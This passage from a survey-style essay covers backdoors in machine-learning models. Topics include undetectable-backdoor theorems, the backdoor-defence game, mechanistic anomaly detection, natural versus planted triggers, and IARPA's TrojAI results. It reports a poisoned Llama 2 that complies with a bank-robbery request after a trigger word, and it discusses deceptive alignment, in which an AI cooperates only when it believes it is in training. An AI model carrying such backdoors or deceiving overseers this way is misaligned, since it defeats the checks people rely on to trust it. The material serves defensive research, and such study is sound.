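That company had only the weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked what a buyer in this position can establish. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. A dishonest firm could build in a backdoor, then sell applicants advice on which digits of their application to change to get approved.

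Formally, the dishonest trainer produces a classifier $\tilde h$, which answers $+1$ or $-1$, and a secret key $bk$. Anyone with the key can turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

$$x' = \text{Activate}(x; bk), \qquad \|x - x'\| \le \gamma, \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish $\tilde h$ from a classifier $h$ that an honest trainer would have produced. For every test $A$ that runs in polynomial time,

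$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, which works like the length of a password, and the right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $n$.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about undetectable backdoors. The first shows that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, on which most cryptography depends), then every training procedure has a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. The second describes backdoors that no efficient test can find even with access to all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that some mathematical problems are hard to solve, the same problems cryptographers use to design codes that should withstand quantum computers.

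Both proofs work by reduction. They show that an efficient test for the backdoor could be used to solve one of these problems efficiently, which experts believe is impossible. The theorems are therefore as reliable as their cryptographic assumptions. If those assumptions hold, no improvement in detectors will produce such a test.

Networks with one hidden layer are much simpler than the ones companies use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim a similar guarantee for pre-trained image classifiers with many layers, under a different hardness assumption.

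Goldwasser and colleagues give four ways in which their backdoors differ from natural adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that fool an untampered model:

- Anyone may find and exploit a natural adversarial example, but using the backdoor takes the secret key.
- A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor even when the honest training method guarantees a model without adversarial examples.
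- A buyer who verifies that the trainer ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data is still exposed, because tampering with the random numbers used in training is enough.
- The backdoor needs a much smaller change to the input. For an input of $d$ numbers, natural adversarial examples need a change of about $\sqrt d$ and the backdoor one of about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for a small $\varepsilon$. With a million numbers and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is roughly 1,000 against 4.

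The secret key is the most important difference, because it would separate a weakness only one person can exploit from one that anyone can. It is also the difference that has held up least well. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues does not prove that outsiders cannot do as well without the key. For the backdoor based on lattice problems, one of those that survive inspection of the weights, an outsider can efficiently do better than the key holder. Goldwasser and colleagues had already noted that anyone who sees one backdoored input can learn to make others. Their other backdoor keeps outsiders out, but they do not claim that it would survive inspection of the weights.

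Bogdanov and colleagues obtained both properties together for a class of deep networks. These networks must start with a fixed layer of random numbers that compresses the input, and their later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The backdoor also works differently, letting a trainer with the key take any input and find a quite different one to which the model responds almost identically. Without the key, finding any such pair is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The honest and backdoored models are so close statistically that even a test with unlimited computing time could hardly distinguish them.

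If honestly and dishonestly trained models are nearly identical, honest models must contain such pairs too. Bogdanov and colleagues confirm that they do, though nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer differs from the honest one in knowing where a pair is, and the weights do not record what a trainer knows. In this case, no examination of the model could establish whether somebody planted the weakness.

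These theorems do not imply that unplanned capabilities are undetectable. They compare a tampered model with the product of honest training, so whatever honest training produces counts as clean, including natural backdoors and dangerous skills. The proofs also depend on a trainer who deliberately exploits a hard mathematical problem. Nobody does that when a model learns arithmetic, and asking it a plain arithmetic question may be enough to reveal the skill.

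Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for ways to neutralise backdoors that cannot be detected. A buyer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the trainer used them, but this does not help if the buyer also depends on the trainer's expertise. Further training may not remove a backdoor, because they show how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training steps leave it unchanged. A buyer can also average the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input, which cancels the effect of small changes. This works only if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and too much averaging makes the model useless. Averaging would also do little about an unwanted skill, which does not depend on a tiny change to the input.

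### Catching a trigger in use

A defender who monitors a running model has something the buyer lacks. If an attacker uses the backdoor, the input that sets it off passes in front of the defender. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this case as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ from a class $\mathcal F$ and a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs.
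2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The second step looks artificial, since real attackers pick their own triggers, but the defender cannot win without it. Suppose each function outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing $x^*$, they could put the original's 1 at $x^*$ and the "backdoored" version's 1 somewhere else. The attacker would then have removed an exception at $x^*$ instead of adding one, and in both cases the defender would see a function and an ordinary-looking input. The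 cats in hats example has a similar obstacle, and there too an assumption removes it.

The main result depends on how flexible the class $\mathcal F$ is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this as the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, loan rules that approve every request up to some limit have a VC dimension of 1. The limit can be set to approve or reject any single request, but no limit approves the larger of two requests and rejects the smaller. Rules with both a minimum and a maximum have a VC dimension of 2.

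With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta\big(\text{VC}(\mathcal F)\cdot\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost surely if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\text{VC}(\mathcal F)$. For a class of dimension 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in ten million gives a product of 0.0001, and the defender will nearly always catch it. If it affects one input in a thousand, the product is 1, and the guarantee may be no better than a coin toss. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, which is the opposite of what happens when testers try inputs at random.

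The defender in this result relearns the function from a sample of the suspect model's labelled examples, small enough that it will usually contain no altered input, and uses it to predict the right answer for the input at hand. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and flags the input if the model's answer differs from the majority prediction. This works when a sample small enough to miss the backdoor is still large enough to learn from, which is why the VC dimension matters. Conversely, an attacker can take a set of inputs that the class can label in every way, choose the labels at random and flip only the trigger's label, so that the result looks like any other random labelling.

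The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also asked what a defender with limited computing time can do. They showed that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that is efficiently learnable. But no efficient defence exists for the class of all logical circuits of reasonable size, even when the defender has the trigger. This second proof assumes one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so a defence that works efficiently on every possible network is unlikely to exist.

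Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. In this analogy, $f$ is the fully cooperative system, $f^*$ is the deceptive one, and the trigger is any input on which $f^*$ stops cooperating. They call defences that rely on learning "unsatisfying" for this purpose. If ordinary learning produced the deceptive system, a defender who relearns the function by a similar process may reproduce the deception. Their own defence may also work only because the trigger in the game is random, whereas an unplanned trigger would depend on the training data and the design of the network.

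This objection shows that a defence proven to work against planted backdoors may offer no protection against an unplanned one, even when both misbehave on the same input. The analogy also requires a cooperative function that the model departs from. An unplanned skill such as arithmetic does not fit the game well, because there is no original model without the skill to compare it with.

They see more promise in defences that examine how a model arrives at an answer, and prove that one such defence works for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. If all inputs are equally likely, a branch that very few inputs reach must be long. The defender therefore counts the tests used to reach an answer and flags the input if there were too many. This takes no more time than running the tree once and involves no learning.

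Other kinds of model are harder. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, even though random inputs regularly give each of its parts every possible combination of values. Someone who watched the parts one at a time would notice nothing unusual. Christiano and colleagues add that ordinary training might also produce models that are hard to interpret in a similar way, though probably not by cryptographic means. A developer, unlike a buyer, could use the training records to help.

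### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The check on decision trees is a small case of mechanistic anomaly detection, the task of determining whether a model produced an output by its usual internal mechanism. For example, a model may label a picture "aeroplane" because it detects wings or because someone put a checkerboard in the corner. The defender does not need to know whether anyone planted the unusual mechanism, so the method can in principle cover both planted and natural backdoors.

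It does need a definition of "usual". In Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, that definition is a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which the defender believes the model works normally. The test is whether the trusted inputs can account for the model's behaviour on a new one. Their method makes many small random changes to the weights and records, after each change, how well the model still supports its original answer to the new input and how well it does on the trusted ones. If two inputs rely on the same machinery, disturbing it should affect both. The score for a new input $x$ is

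$$\text{score}(x) = \text{average over trusted } z_i \text{ of } \; \text{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big)$$

where $w$ stands for the altered weights, $\ell$ for the model's error and $\hat y$ for the answer the unaltered model gave. A low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

Keenan and colleagues first tested this on image classifiers with planted backdoors, using seven attacks and four datasets. They scored defences from 0 to 1, with higher scores for stopping the attack and lower scores for losing accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5. With 5 percent of the training data poisoned, their method averaged 0.93 and the best rival 0.83. The 0.93 is for the best of three variants (the others reached 0.89 and 0.91), and for every method that scores individual inputs, they chose the alarm threshold that gave the best result, which a defender without labelled attacks could not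 do. With only 0.1 percent poisoned, their method scored 0.63 and the best rival 0.59.

The results on language models, measured by AUROC, are more striking. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Planted behaviour | Functional attribution | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt sets off a hostile reply (2-billion-parameter model, longest training) | 1.000 | 0.972 |
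| A biography of a software engineer sets off the reply | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| A fixed tag, in a model trained to hide the difference from detectors | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The competing methods all look for odd patterns in a model's internal activations, which an attacker can train the model to disguise. The method from Keenan and colleagues does not rely on those patterns, which probably explains its advantage in the last row. But they did not test it against a model trained specifically to evade it, and the history of backdoor defences suggests that attackers will train such models.

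One experiment went beyond ordinary backdoors and tested a "quirky" language model, which researchers had trained to play two characters. Alice judges sums correctly, while Bob judges them after adding one to the first digit of the answer, so he thinks 12 + 14 is 36. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly. This result covers only one arithmetic task, so it does not overturn an earlier, less encouraging finding. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors on a set of such models and found none that was effective across all models and tasks.

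High scores on balanced test sets are also a poor guide to false alarms in use. Suppose a detector catches every trigger and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal inputs. If one request in a million contains a trigger, the defender gets about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. The method is also slow. On a high-end processor, it took about 12 seconds per input with the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter one, while the rival detectors needed about a tenth of a second with the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it as a second check on inputs that a faster monitor has already flagged.

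The approach fits triggered behaviour better than routine skills, and Keenan and colleagues' theory helps to explain why. A model's performance on trusted data is sensitive to some changes in its weights and barely affected by others. A backdoor that relied heavily on the sensitive part would damage ordinary performance, and standard tests would probably expose it. A hidden backdoor therefore has to depend mostly on weights that matter little for ordinary inputs, which distinguishes it from the trusted examples. Keenan and colleagues found this pattern in a toy network of about 12,500 weights but have not confirmed it in large ones.

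By contrast, a model's ordinary performance depends on the skills it uses every day. For example, a coding model may learn, without anyone intending it, to find security holes in other people's programs. It may well do so with the same machinery it uses to find bugs for its owner. If the trusted set contains ordinary debugging, that machinery counts as normal, and an attacker's request will look normal too. The contamination tests by Keenan and colleagues are consistent with this. AUROC for the variant that had done best on clean trusted data fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5 percent of the trusted images contained the trigger they were looking for, but it did not fall when the same share contained a different trigger.

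Latent skills are also hard to detect because the detector can only evaluate outputs the model produces. It has nothing to flag until somebody finds a prompt that elicits the skill. Then it may flag an unusual mechanism, but it cannot identify the skill or determine whether it is dangerous.

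## Experiments comparing planted and natural backdoors

Natural and planted backdoors work the same way but differ in origin, so running the same detectors on both can show whether detection depends on traces of an attacker or only on a working trigger. Researchers have done this with image and text classifiers, at first because natural triggers kept setting off detectors meant for planted ones.

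### Trigger inversion and weight analysis

Suppose someone suspects that a patch can make a model put any image into class $y_t$. Trigger inversion looks for that patch by treating the mask $m$ and the pattern $\delta$ in the patch formula as unknowns:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

The searcher needs the model's weights and some clean images, often only a hundred or so, and proceeds as follows:

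1. Stamp a starting mask and pattern on every clean image.
2. Run the stamped images through the model and measure how far its answers are from $y_t$.
3. Add a penalty that grows with the size of the mask.
4. Work out how the total would change if each number in $m$ and $\delta$ were slightly higher or lower, and adjust them in the direction that reduces it.
5. Repeat until the total stops falling, then start again with another target class.

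Tao and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

$$\min_{m,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L\big(f(x'), y_t\big) + \lambda k\left(\frac{\|m\|_0}{\beta}\right)^{b}\right]$$

where $f$ is the model, $L$ its error relative to the target class, $\|m\|_0$ the number of pixels the mask covers, and $\beta$ the largest size the searcher allows. The constants $\lambda$, $k$ and $b$ set how severe the penalty is. With $b = 4$, for example, a mask of twice the permitted size costs 16 times as much as one at the limit. Without a penalty the search would always succeed, since a photograph of a cat pasted over the whole image makes any good model answer "cat". Only a small trigger is suspicious.

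The formula does not depend on the model's history, so the search finds any small pattern that reliably changes the answer, whether an attacker or ordinary training caused that effect.

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model on any input, so it is fast and needs little compute. According to Reese and colleagues, it is much less effective on large models, where a trojan's effect on the weights becomes statistically insignificant. It is probably also poor at finding natural backdoors, because if the clean reference models have them too, a model with natural backdoors won't look unusual in comparison.

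### Natural counterparts of planted attacks

Tao and colleagues looked for a natural counterpart to each of 20 published methods of planting a backdoor. To avoid writing 20 detectors, they grouped the attacks by what the trigger changes and how to measure the change. Attacks on images fell into four classes, in which the trigger replaces a limited number of pixels, changes the whole image by a small total amount, adds an overlay that changes no single pixel by much, or alters the style of the picture, as an Instagram filter does. For text, the trigger may change characters, words or sentence structure.

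"Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models" first tested its image detectors on models with planted triggers, to confirm that they could recover those triggers. It then scanned 56 normally trained models from the internet: 40 for images, 14 for text and two for analysing compiled programs. An image trigger counted as a natural backdoor only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind. The detectors found 315 natural backdoors in all, with at least one in every model.

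Three existing scanners, built for planted backdoors, found far fewer natural backdoors in the downloaded models than the new detectors did. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) 53 and DualTanh 65. The gap mostly reflects how widely each tool searched, rather than a difference between planted and natural triggers. The three scanners found only patches, while the new detectors covered all four classes. A scanner that looks only for patches will miss planted overlays as well as natural ones. The three scanners found natural patches without being adapted to them.

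One natural patch caused VGG16 to assign 93.82 percent of the ImageNet validation images to a single wrong class. The patch measures about 22 by 22 pixels on a 224 by 224 image, or about 1 percent of its area. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues show for comparison, from a poisoned ImageNet model, measures about 48 by 48 pixels and covers 4.6 percent of the image, so an attacker using the natural patch would have a smaller area to conceal.

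Text needs a different search method because words cannot be adjusted gradually the way pixel brightness can. Tools for text represent each position in the trigger as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, then adjust the weights until one word dominates. This search found the word "tomatoes", which changed the classification of positive reviews to negative on test sets from both IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. The name of the second site may be part of the reason, though Tao and colleagues do not explain why the word has this effect.

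Some kinds of planted attack had much stronger natural counterparts than others. These are the average success rates of natural triggers that aim to send every image to one class, across 20 models trained on the CIFAR-10 images:

| Planted attack used as template | What the trigger does | Success of the natural counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | Mixes in half of an image from another class | 99.95% |
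| Invisible | Adds faint noise to the whole image | 95.5% |
| Patch | Replaces a small area | 88.3% |
| Blend | Overlays a faint pattern | 86.4% |
| Filter | Changes the picture's style | 68.0% |
| Input-aware | Changes shape and place with each image | 57.7% |
| WaNet | Warps the image slightly | 31.5% |

The top row is questionable because Tao and colleagues' definition requires a trigger to leave a human's answer unchanged, and it is not obvious what a human should answer when half the picture comes from another class. In practice, they limited the trigger's size instead of using human judgement. One of their text triggers, "compelling refreshing refreshing", raises a similar doubt. It turns negative reviews positive, but the words are praise, and a classifier that counts them in a film's favour is not obviously wrong. The total of 315 would be lower under a stricter reading of the definition,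 but the VGG16 patch and "tomatoes" would still count.

Tao and colleagues conclude that WaNet has no natural counterpart, because its trigger twists lines in a way that does not occur in real photographs. Finding a working trigger of that kind in a model would be some evidence that a person had planted it. A small patch trigger would be much weaker evidence, because clean models have those too.

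Some natural backdoors also match none of the templates. Tao and colleagues tried a kind of trigger for which they had no planted example to copy, a fixed change to an image's frequencies (the fine and coarse ripples that add up to the picture). A defender who learned only from past attacks would not have looked for this trigger, but it succeeded on average 89.4 percent of the time on 20 models.

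### Where natural backdoors come from

To find the cause of natural backdoors, Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three image classifiers and tried them on five others with different designs but the same training data. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. The researchers infer that the main cause is the dataset, from which different models learn the same superficial features.

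The design of the network matters less. Triggers built on two networks from the same design family worked better on networks in that family than on others, with some exceptions. The training settings matter even less. Retraining one classifier with smaller batches of images lowered the old triggers' success rate by about 20 percentage points, but they still worked around half the time.

Natural backdoors are less private than planted ones. An attacker could train a model on a public dataset, search that model for triggers, and use them against a company's model trained on the same data without seeing its weights. A planted trigger gives no such advantage against a model that hasn't been tampered with in the same way.

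Several defences that work on planted triggers failed on natural ones, and here the triggers' origin does seem to be the reason. One defence, STRIP, checks each incoming input by overlaying it on many clean images. A planted trigger tends to dominate the mixture, so the model keeps giving the same answer, which reveals the trigger. Natural triggers lost their effect in the mixture. Tao and colleagues set STRIP to reject 1 percent of clean inputs and counted a model as protected if fewer than 20 percent of triggered inputs got through. STRIP protected three of 20 models against patches that work on every class, and none against style changes.

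Fine-pruning did little better. It removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, where planted backdoors often reside, but it left natural patches about as effective as before. Tao and colleagues argue that both defences fail because natural triggers exploit features the model normally uses, so the triggers do not stand out from clean inputs and removing inactive neurons does not affect them.

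Model hardening works better. The developer inverts triggers during further training, stamps them on clean images, and teaches the model to give the right answer anyway. It needs no theory of where the trigger came from, and earlier work had already used it to remove both planted and natural patches. Tao and colleagues measured how far the protection extends on one classifier:

| | Ordinary accuracy | Patch | Moving patch | Composite | Filter | Sunrise style |
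|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before hardening** | 93.1% | 95.0% | 75.4% | 100% | 47.6% | 89.9% |
| **Hardened against patches** | 91.0% | 26.9% | 11.5% | 100% | 35.9% | 73.3% |
| **Hardened against style changes** | 92.0% | 82.1% | 52.9% | 100% | 0% | 35.8% |

All columns after the first give the success rate of the best natural trigger found. Hardening against patches also protected the model from patches that move around the image, but only slightly from style changes, and neither treatment affected the composite trigger. The treatments lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. For full protection, a developer would have to harden the model against each class separately, which is impossible for classes nobody has thought of.

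### Natural triggers as false alarms

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had treated natural triggers as a nuisance. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, wanted to identify models that somebody had tampered with, and natural triggers made clean models look guilty. (Tao is an author of both papers. This Liu is not the one who defined neural trojans in 2017.)

One example is a clean image classifier that distinguishes hummingbirds from juncos. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels, showing what look like a junco's eye and beak, made the model classify 78 percent of hummingbirds as juncos. In another clean model, from the second round of the TrojAI competition, two classes of synthetic traffic sign were both blue octagons with different symbols in the middle. ABS found a patch that made the model classify one sign as the other, and the patch resembled the symbol on that other sign. Both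 ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as trojaned.

Up to 40 percent of the 552 clean models in that round had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. Limiting the search to very small triggers would reduce the false alarms, but it could miss planted triggers, which ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels in the same round. When Liu and colleagues set ABS to search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the clean models.

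EX-RAY is an extra check on triggers that another scanner has found. It rests on the idea that a natural trigger borrows whatever distinguishes the two classes, as the beak does, while a planted trigger brings in something foreign. Let $g(x)$ be the features a model has computed from image $x$ by some late layer, and $h$ the rest of the network, which turns features into an answer. For a victim image $x_v$ of class $V$ and a target image $x_t$ of class $T$, EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of features $M$ whose exchange swaps the answers:

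$$h\big(g(x_v)(1-M) + g(x_t)M\big) = T, \qquad h\big(g(x_t)(1-M) + g(x_v)M\big) = V$$

$M$ has a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, where 1 means "swap it completely". The method computes one mask, $M_1$, from ordinary images of the two classes, and another, $M_2$, from victim images with and without the trigger. It calls the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i}, M_{2,i}) > \beta \cdot \min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\; \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

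$\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has five features and the classes differ in the third and fifth, so that $M_1 = (0,0,1,0,1)$. A trigger with the same mask overlaps completely and counts as natural, while one with $M_2 = (1,1,0,0,0)$ has no overlap and counts as planted. Because the search for masks is partly random and can miss an overlap, EX-RAY also counts a trigger as natural if each mask still swaps the answers when used in place of the other.

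Liu and colleagues tested this on models from TrojAI and on a few ImageNet classifiers. They deliberately let ABS search for large triggers so that it would miss few planted ones and raise many false alarms.

| Models | ABS alone: planted found | ABS alone: false alarms | With EX-RAY: planted found | With EX-RAY: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon triggers | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 198 of 276 | 19 of 552 |
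| Round 2, filter triggers | 260 of 276 | 293 of 552 | 204 of 276 | 32 of 552 |
| Round 4, polygon triggers | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 105 of 143 | 53 of 504 |
| ImageNet, patch triggers | 7 of 7 | 7 of 17 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 17 |

The first row shows a large improvement, but EX-RAY wrongly classified the planted trigger as natural in 56 of the 254 trojaned models that ABS caught. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common trojaned models are. If ten models in a thousand were trojaned, ABS at these rates would flag about nine of them along with 391 clean models. Adding EX-RAY would leave about seven trojaned models and 34 clean ones, which is few enough to investigate.

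The theory of indistinguishable features implies that the method must assume something about attackers. An attacker who built a trigger from the target's own features, such as a junco's beak, would violate that assumption.

Liu and colleagues give practical reasons for separating planted backdoors from natural ones. They consider a model with a planted backdoor malicious and say nobody should use it. A model with a natural backdoor, such as one that confuses similar birds, is in their view usable with care, and its developer is not to blame. They also write in their introduction that planted triggers are easier to remove, while a natural one may come from a real resemblance between classes that no training will eliminate.

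Tao and colleagues would count the junco patch as a discovery, because an attacker can use it. The two papers disagree more about the purpose of a scan than about the evidence. EX-RAY's verdict matters to a buyer deciding whether to trust the vendor, but it is almost irrelevant to one who wants to know whether a stranger can fool the model. Discarding natural triggers would hide from that second buyer some of the triggers a stranger could use.

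### What TrojAI measured

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme ran as a series of competitions. In each round, research teams received a collection of clean and trojaned models and built detectors to classify further models on a government server. The organisers had trained the models, so they knew which ones had trojans, but the teams had to work from the finished model and a few clean examples. Early rounds used image classifiers. Later ones covered sentiment analysis, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and, after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models, large language models. A second phase, from 2022, added the removal of trojans.

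Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion is more powerful than weight analysis, especially on larger models, but needs more computation. On the hidden test sets of rounds 2 to 4, ABS with EX-RAY achieved an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for ABS alone. In round 3, a classifier that pooled 17 detectors from three teams beat any classifier that used only one team's detectors. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took the teams considerable work.

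This poor transfer between domains bears on whether planted trojans and unplanned capabilities belong in a single category. If a detector has to be rebuilt to find the same kind of planted trigger in text instead of images, there is little reason to expect it to find an unplanned capability, which differs in kind from a planted trigger.

The programme's evaluators also studied natural trojans. One of their stated goals was to learn whether detectors that are better at finding malicious trojans are also better at finding natural ones. None of their three studies on classical networks measured this correlation, which would have been the best available evidence on whether the same methods can detect both.

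The evaluators first ran a search, using each team's best detector, for clean models that at least half the teams had misclassified as trojaned. Across the first 12 rounds they found 126 such models out of 1,730, or about 7 percent, with the share ranging from 1 percent in round 11 to 14 percent in rounds 1 and 5. To find what these models had in common, the evaluators compared their training settings with those of 10,000 same-sized groups of randomly drawn clean models. In round 4, the misclassified models had unusually strong adversarial training, which trains a model to resist small malicious changes to its input. In round 5, half of them were trained on the same dataset of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use.

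These patterns did not hold in every round. The evaluators tested each setting separately, with a threshold that about one in twenty unrelated settings would cross by chance. The result on adversarial training is also hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' report that IARPA had introduced such training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. Most importantly, nobody checked whether the misjudged models contained working triggers. They may contain them, or the detectors may perform poorly on models trained in an unusual way.

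The second study did look for triggers. The evaluators searched each round 11 traffic-sign model, clean or trojaned, for patches that would make it misread a sign. They tried patches of three sizes, placed on the sign or in a corner of the picture, and repeated each search five times. Large patches worked on almost every model. For most sizes and positions, clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable.

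The exception was small patches on the sign, which most resembled the planted triggers. Some of the trojaned models, but none of the clean ones, had patches that worked more than 80 percent of the time. The evaluators found that many of these patches were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73 percent of these patches caused the same misclassification as that trigger, and most looked similar to it. Once the evaluators removed the patches that overlapped with planted triggers, the difference between clean and trojaned models disappeared. The planted triggers worked almost 100 percent of the time, and the evaluators concluded that they were "effectively a different class of attack".

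That is hard to reconcile with a natural patch that fools VGG16 on 94 percent of images, but several differences between the experiments may explain the discrepancy. Many of the round 11 models had defences against adversarial attack. The patches also had to work under simulated rain, fog and changes of position, while the VGG16 patch was pasted directly onto finished photographs. Only one of the 108 clean models in round 11 had fooled half the teams, so these models were unlikely to have strong natural triggers. The conclusion that natural triggers did not interfere with the programme's scores is reasonable for round 11, but less certain for a round with a false-alarm problem, such as round 5.

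In the third study, the evaluators looked for circumstances, instead of patterns, that change how often a model errs. They imagine a classifier that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army that knew this could build a pitch on a base to make it pass for a school in satellite pictures. To measure such weaknesses, they compared a model's error rate $p$ on $n$ images that have some attribute with its error rate $p'$ on $n'$ images of the same class that lack it. With $p^*$ as the error rate of both groups together, the score is

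$$S = \frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac1n+\frac1{n'}\right)}}$$

They applied it to a satellite-image classifier that was right 67 percent of the time. A negative score means the classifier made fewer errors inside a given window of time or longitude than outside it. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning, and −15.5 for one band of longitude.

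Scores that large leave little doubt that a difference exists, but they do not measure how large it is, because they also depend on the number of images. If error rates were 32 and 30 percent, the score would be about 1 with 1,000 images in each group and about 10 with 100,000. The evaluators also tried many windows and kept the most extreme score, which inflates it. They suggested that future work check whether backdoor detectors raise more false alarms on models with high scores.

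### Attention to triggers in language models

The final report's chapter on natural trojans in large language models defines them as harmful behaviours that come from patterns in untampered training data, such as stereotypes, but the experiments all use planted triggers. The evaluators examined whether a trojaned model attends unusually strongly to its trigger. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier words when it produces the next one.

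The evaluators ran one experiment on a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that other researchers had poisoned through the human feedback used to train it. The model refused to help with robbing a bank, but complied when the question ended with the invented word "CalatheaOrnata". Averaging attention over all 32 layers, the evaluators found that the compliant reply attended strongly to that word. They acknowledge that this is partly an artefact, because the model splits the trigger into seven fragments and recombining them raises the word's score. They did not test a clean version of this model.

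A comparison using the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 is better controlled. One trojaned copy became condescending after the word "thick" and another after "seriously". On two sets of five prompts, each trojaned copy attended more to its own trigger than the clean model or the other trojaned copy did. This is a plausible sign of a planted trigger, but measuring it requires already knowing the trigger. The comparison did not include natural trojans, so it does not show whether natural and planted triggers look alike inside a language model. The evaluators hope that similar work on natural trojans will follow.

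### A flawed model or an attacked one

In their executive summary, Reese and colleagues describe natural trojans as "blurring the line between a flawed model and a maliciously attacked one", because attackers could exploit them like planted triggers. Their example is a model that associates cows with grass.

The claim that planted and natural backdoors belong to one category is mostly right for someone who wants to exploit a model, since an attacker can use any reliable weakness, whatever its origin. Natural triggers were close to planted ones in reliability in the downloaded models, but clearly weaker in round 11. Scanners based on trigger inversion also have trouble telling the two apart, which is why they raise so many alarms on clean models and why EX-RAY needed a further test to separate them.

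The distinction between planted and natural backdoors is clearer for someone who has to respond to one. STRIP and fine-pruning work only when the trigger is foreign to the model's normal task. A planted backdoor is also evidence that someone acted deliberately, so it gives a buyer reason to examine everything else the supplier provided. A weakness learned from public data gives no such reason, and switching suppliers may not remove it, as with an unplanned skill. The cow example obscures this difference because it uses "trojan" for any mistaken association. A model that needs grass to recognise a cow is flawed, but the grass is a trigger only if adding it to other pictures reliably makes the model answer "cow".

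Most of the evidence that the same methods work on both planted and natural backdoors comes from trigger inversion and model hardening, which deal with a trigger's effects. Methods that look for signs of tampering transfer poorly to natural backdoors.

Even trigger inversion has passed this test only on unplanned faults, and there is reason to doubt that it would find an unplanned skill, because the search needs a target. A classifier with ten classes has ten possible targets, or 90 pairs of classes if the trigger has to work on only one class at a time. ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 999,000 pairs, but they can still all be listed. The clean images also come with correct answers, so a mistake is easy to recognise.

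Someone searching for an unknown skill has neither advantage. To find a prompt that brings the skill out, they must specify what output would count as success, which requires already suspecting what the skill is. The word "tomatoes" makes a classifier mislabel a review but doesn't give it a new ability. Testing whether a search can uncover hidden skills requires models that contain them, and researchers have built such models mainly from language models.

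## Planted behaviours in language models as a test of search methods

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2021 that detectors be tested on implanted functions. Researchers planted faults in classifiers, and in language models they can hide skills as well as faults.

### Skills behind a password

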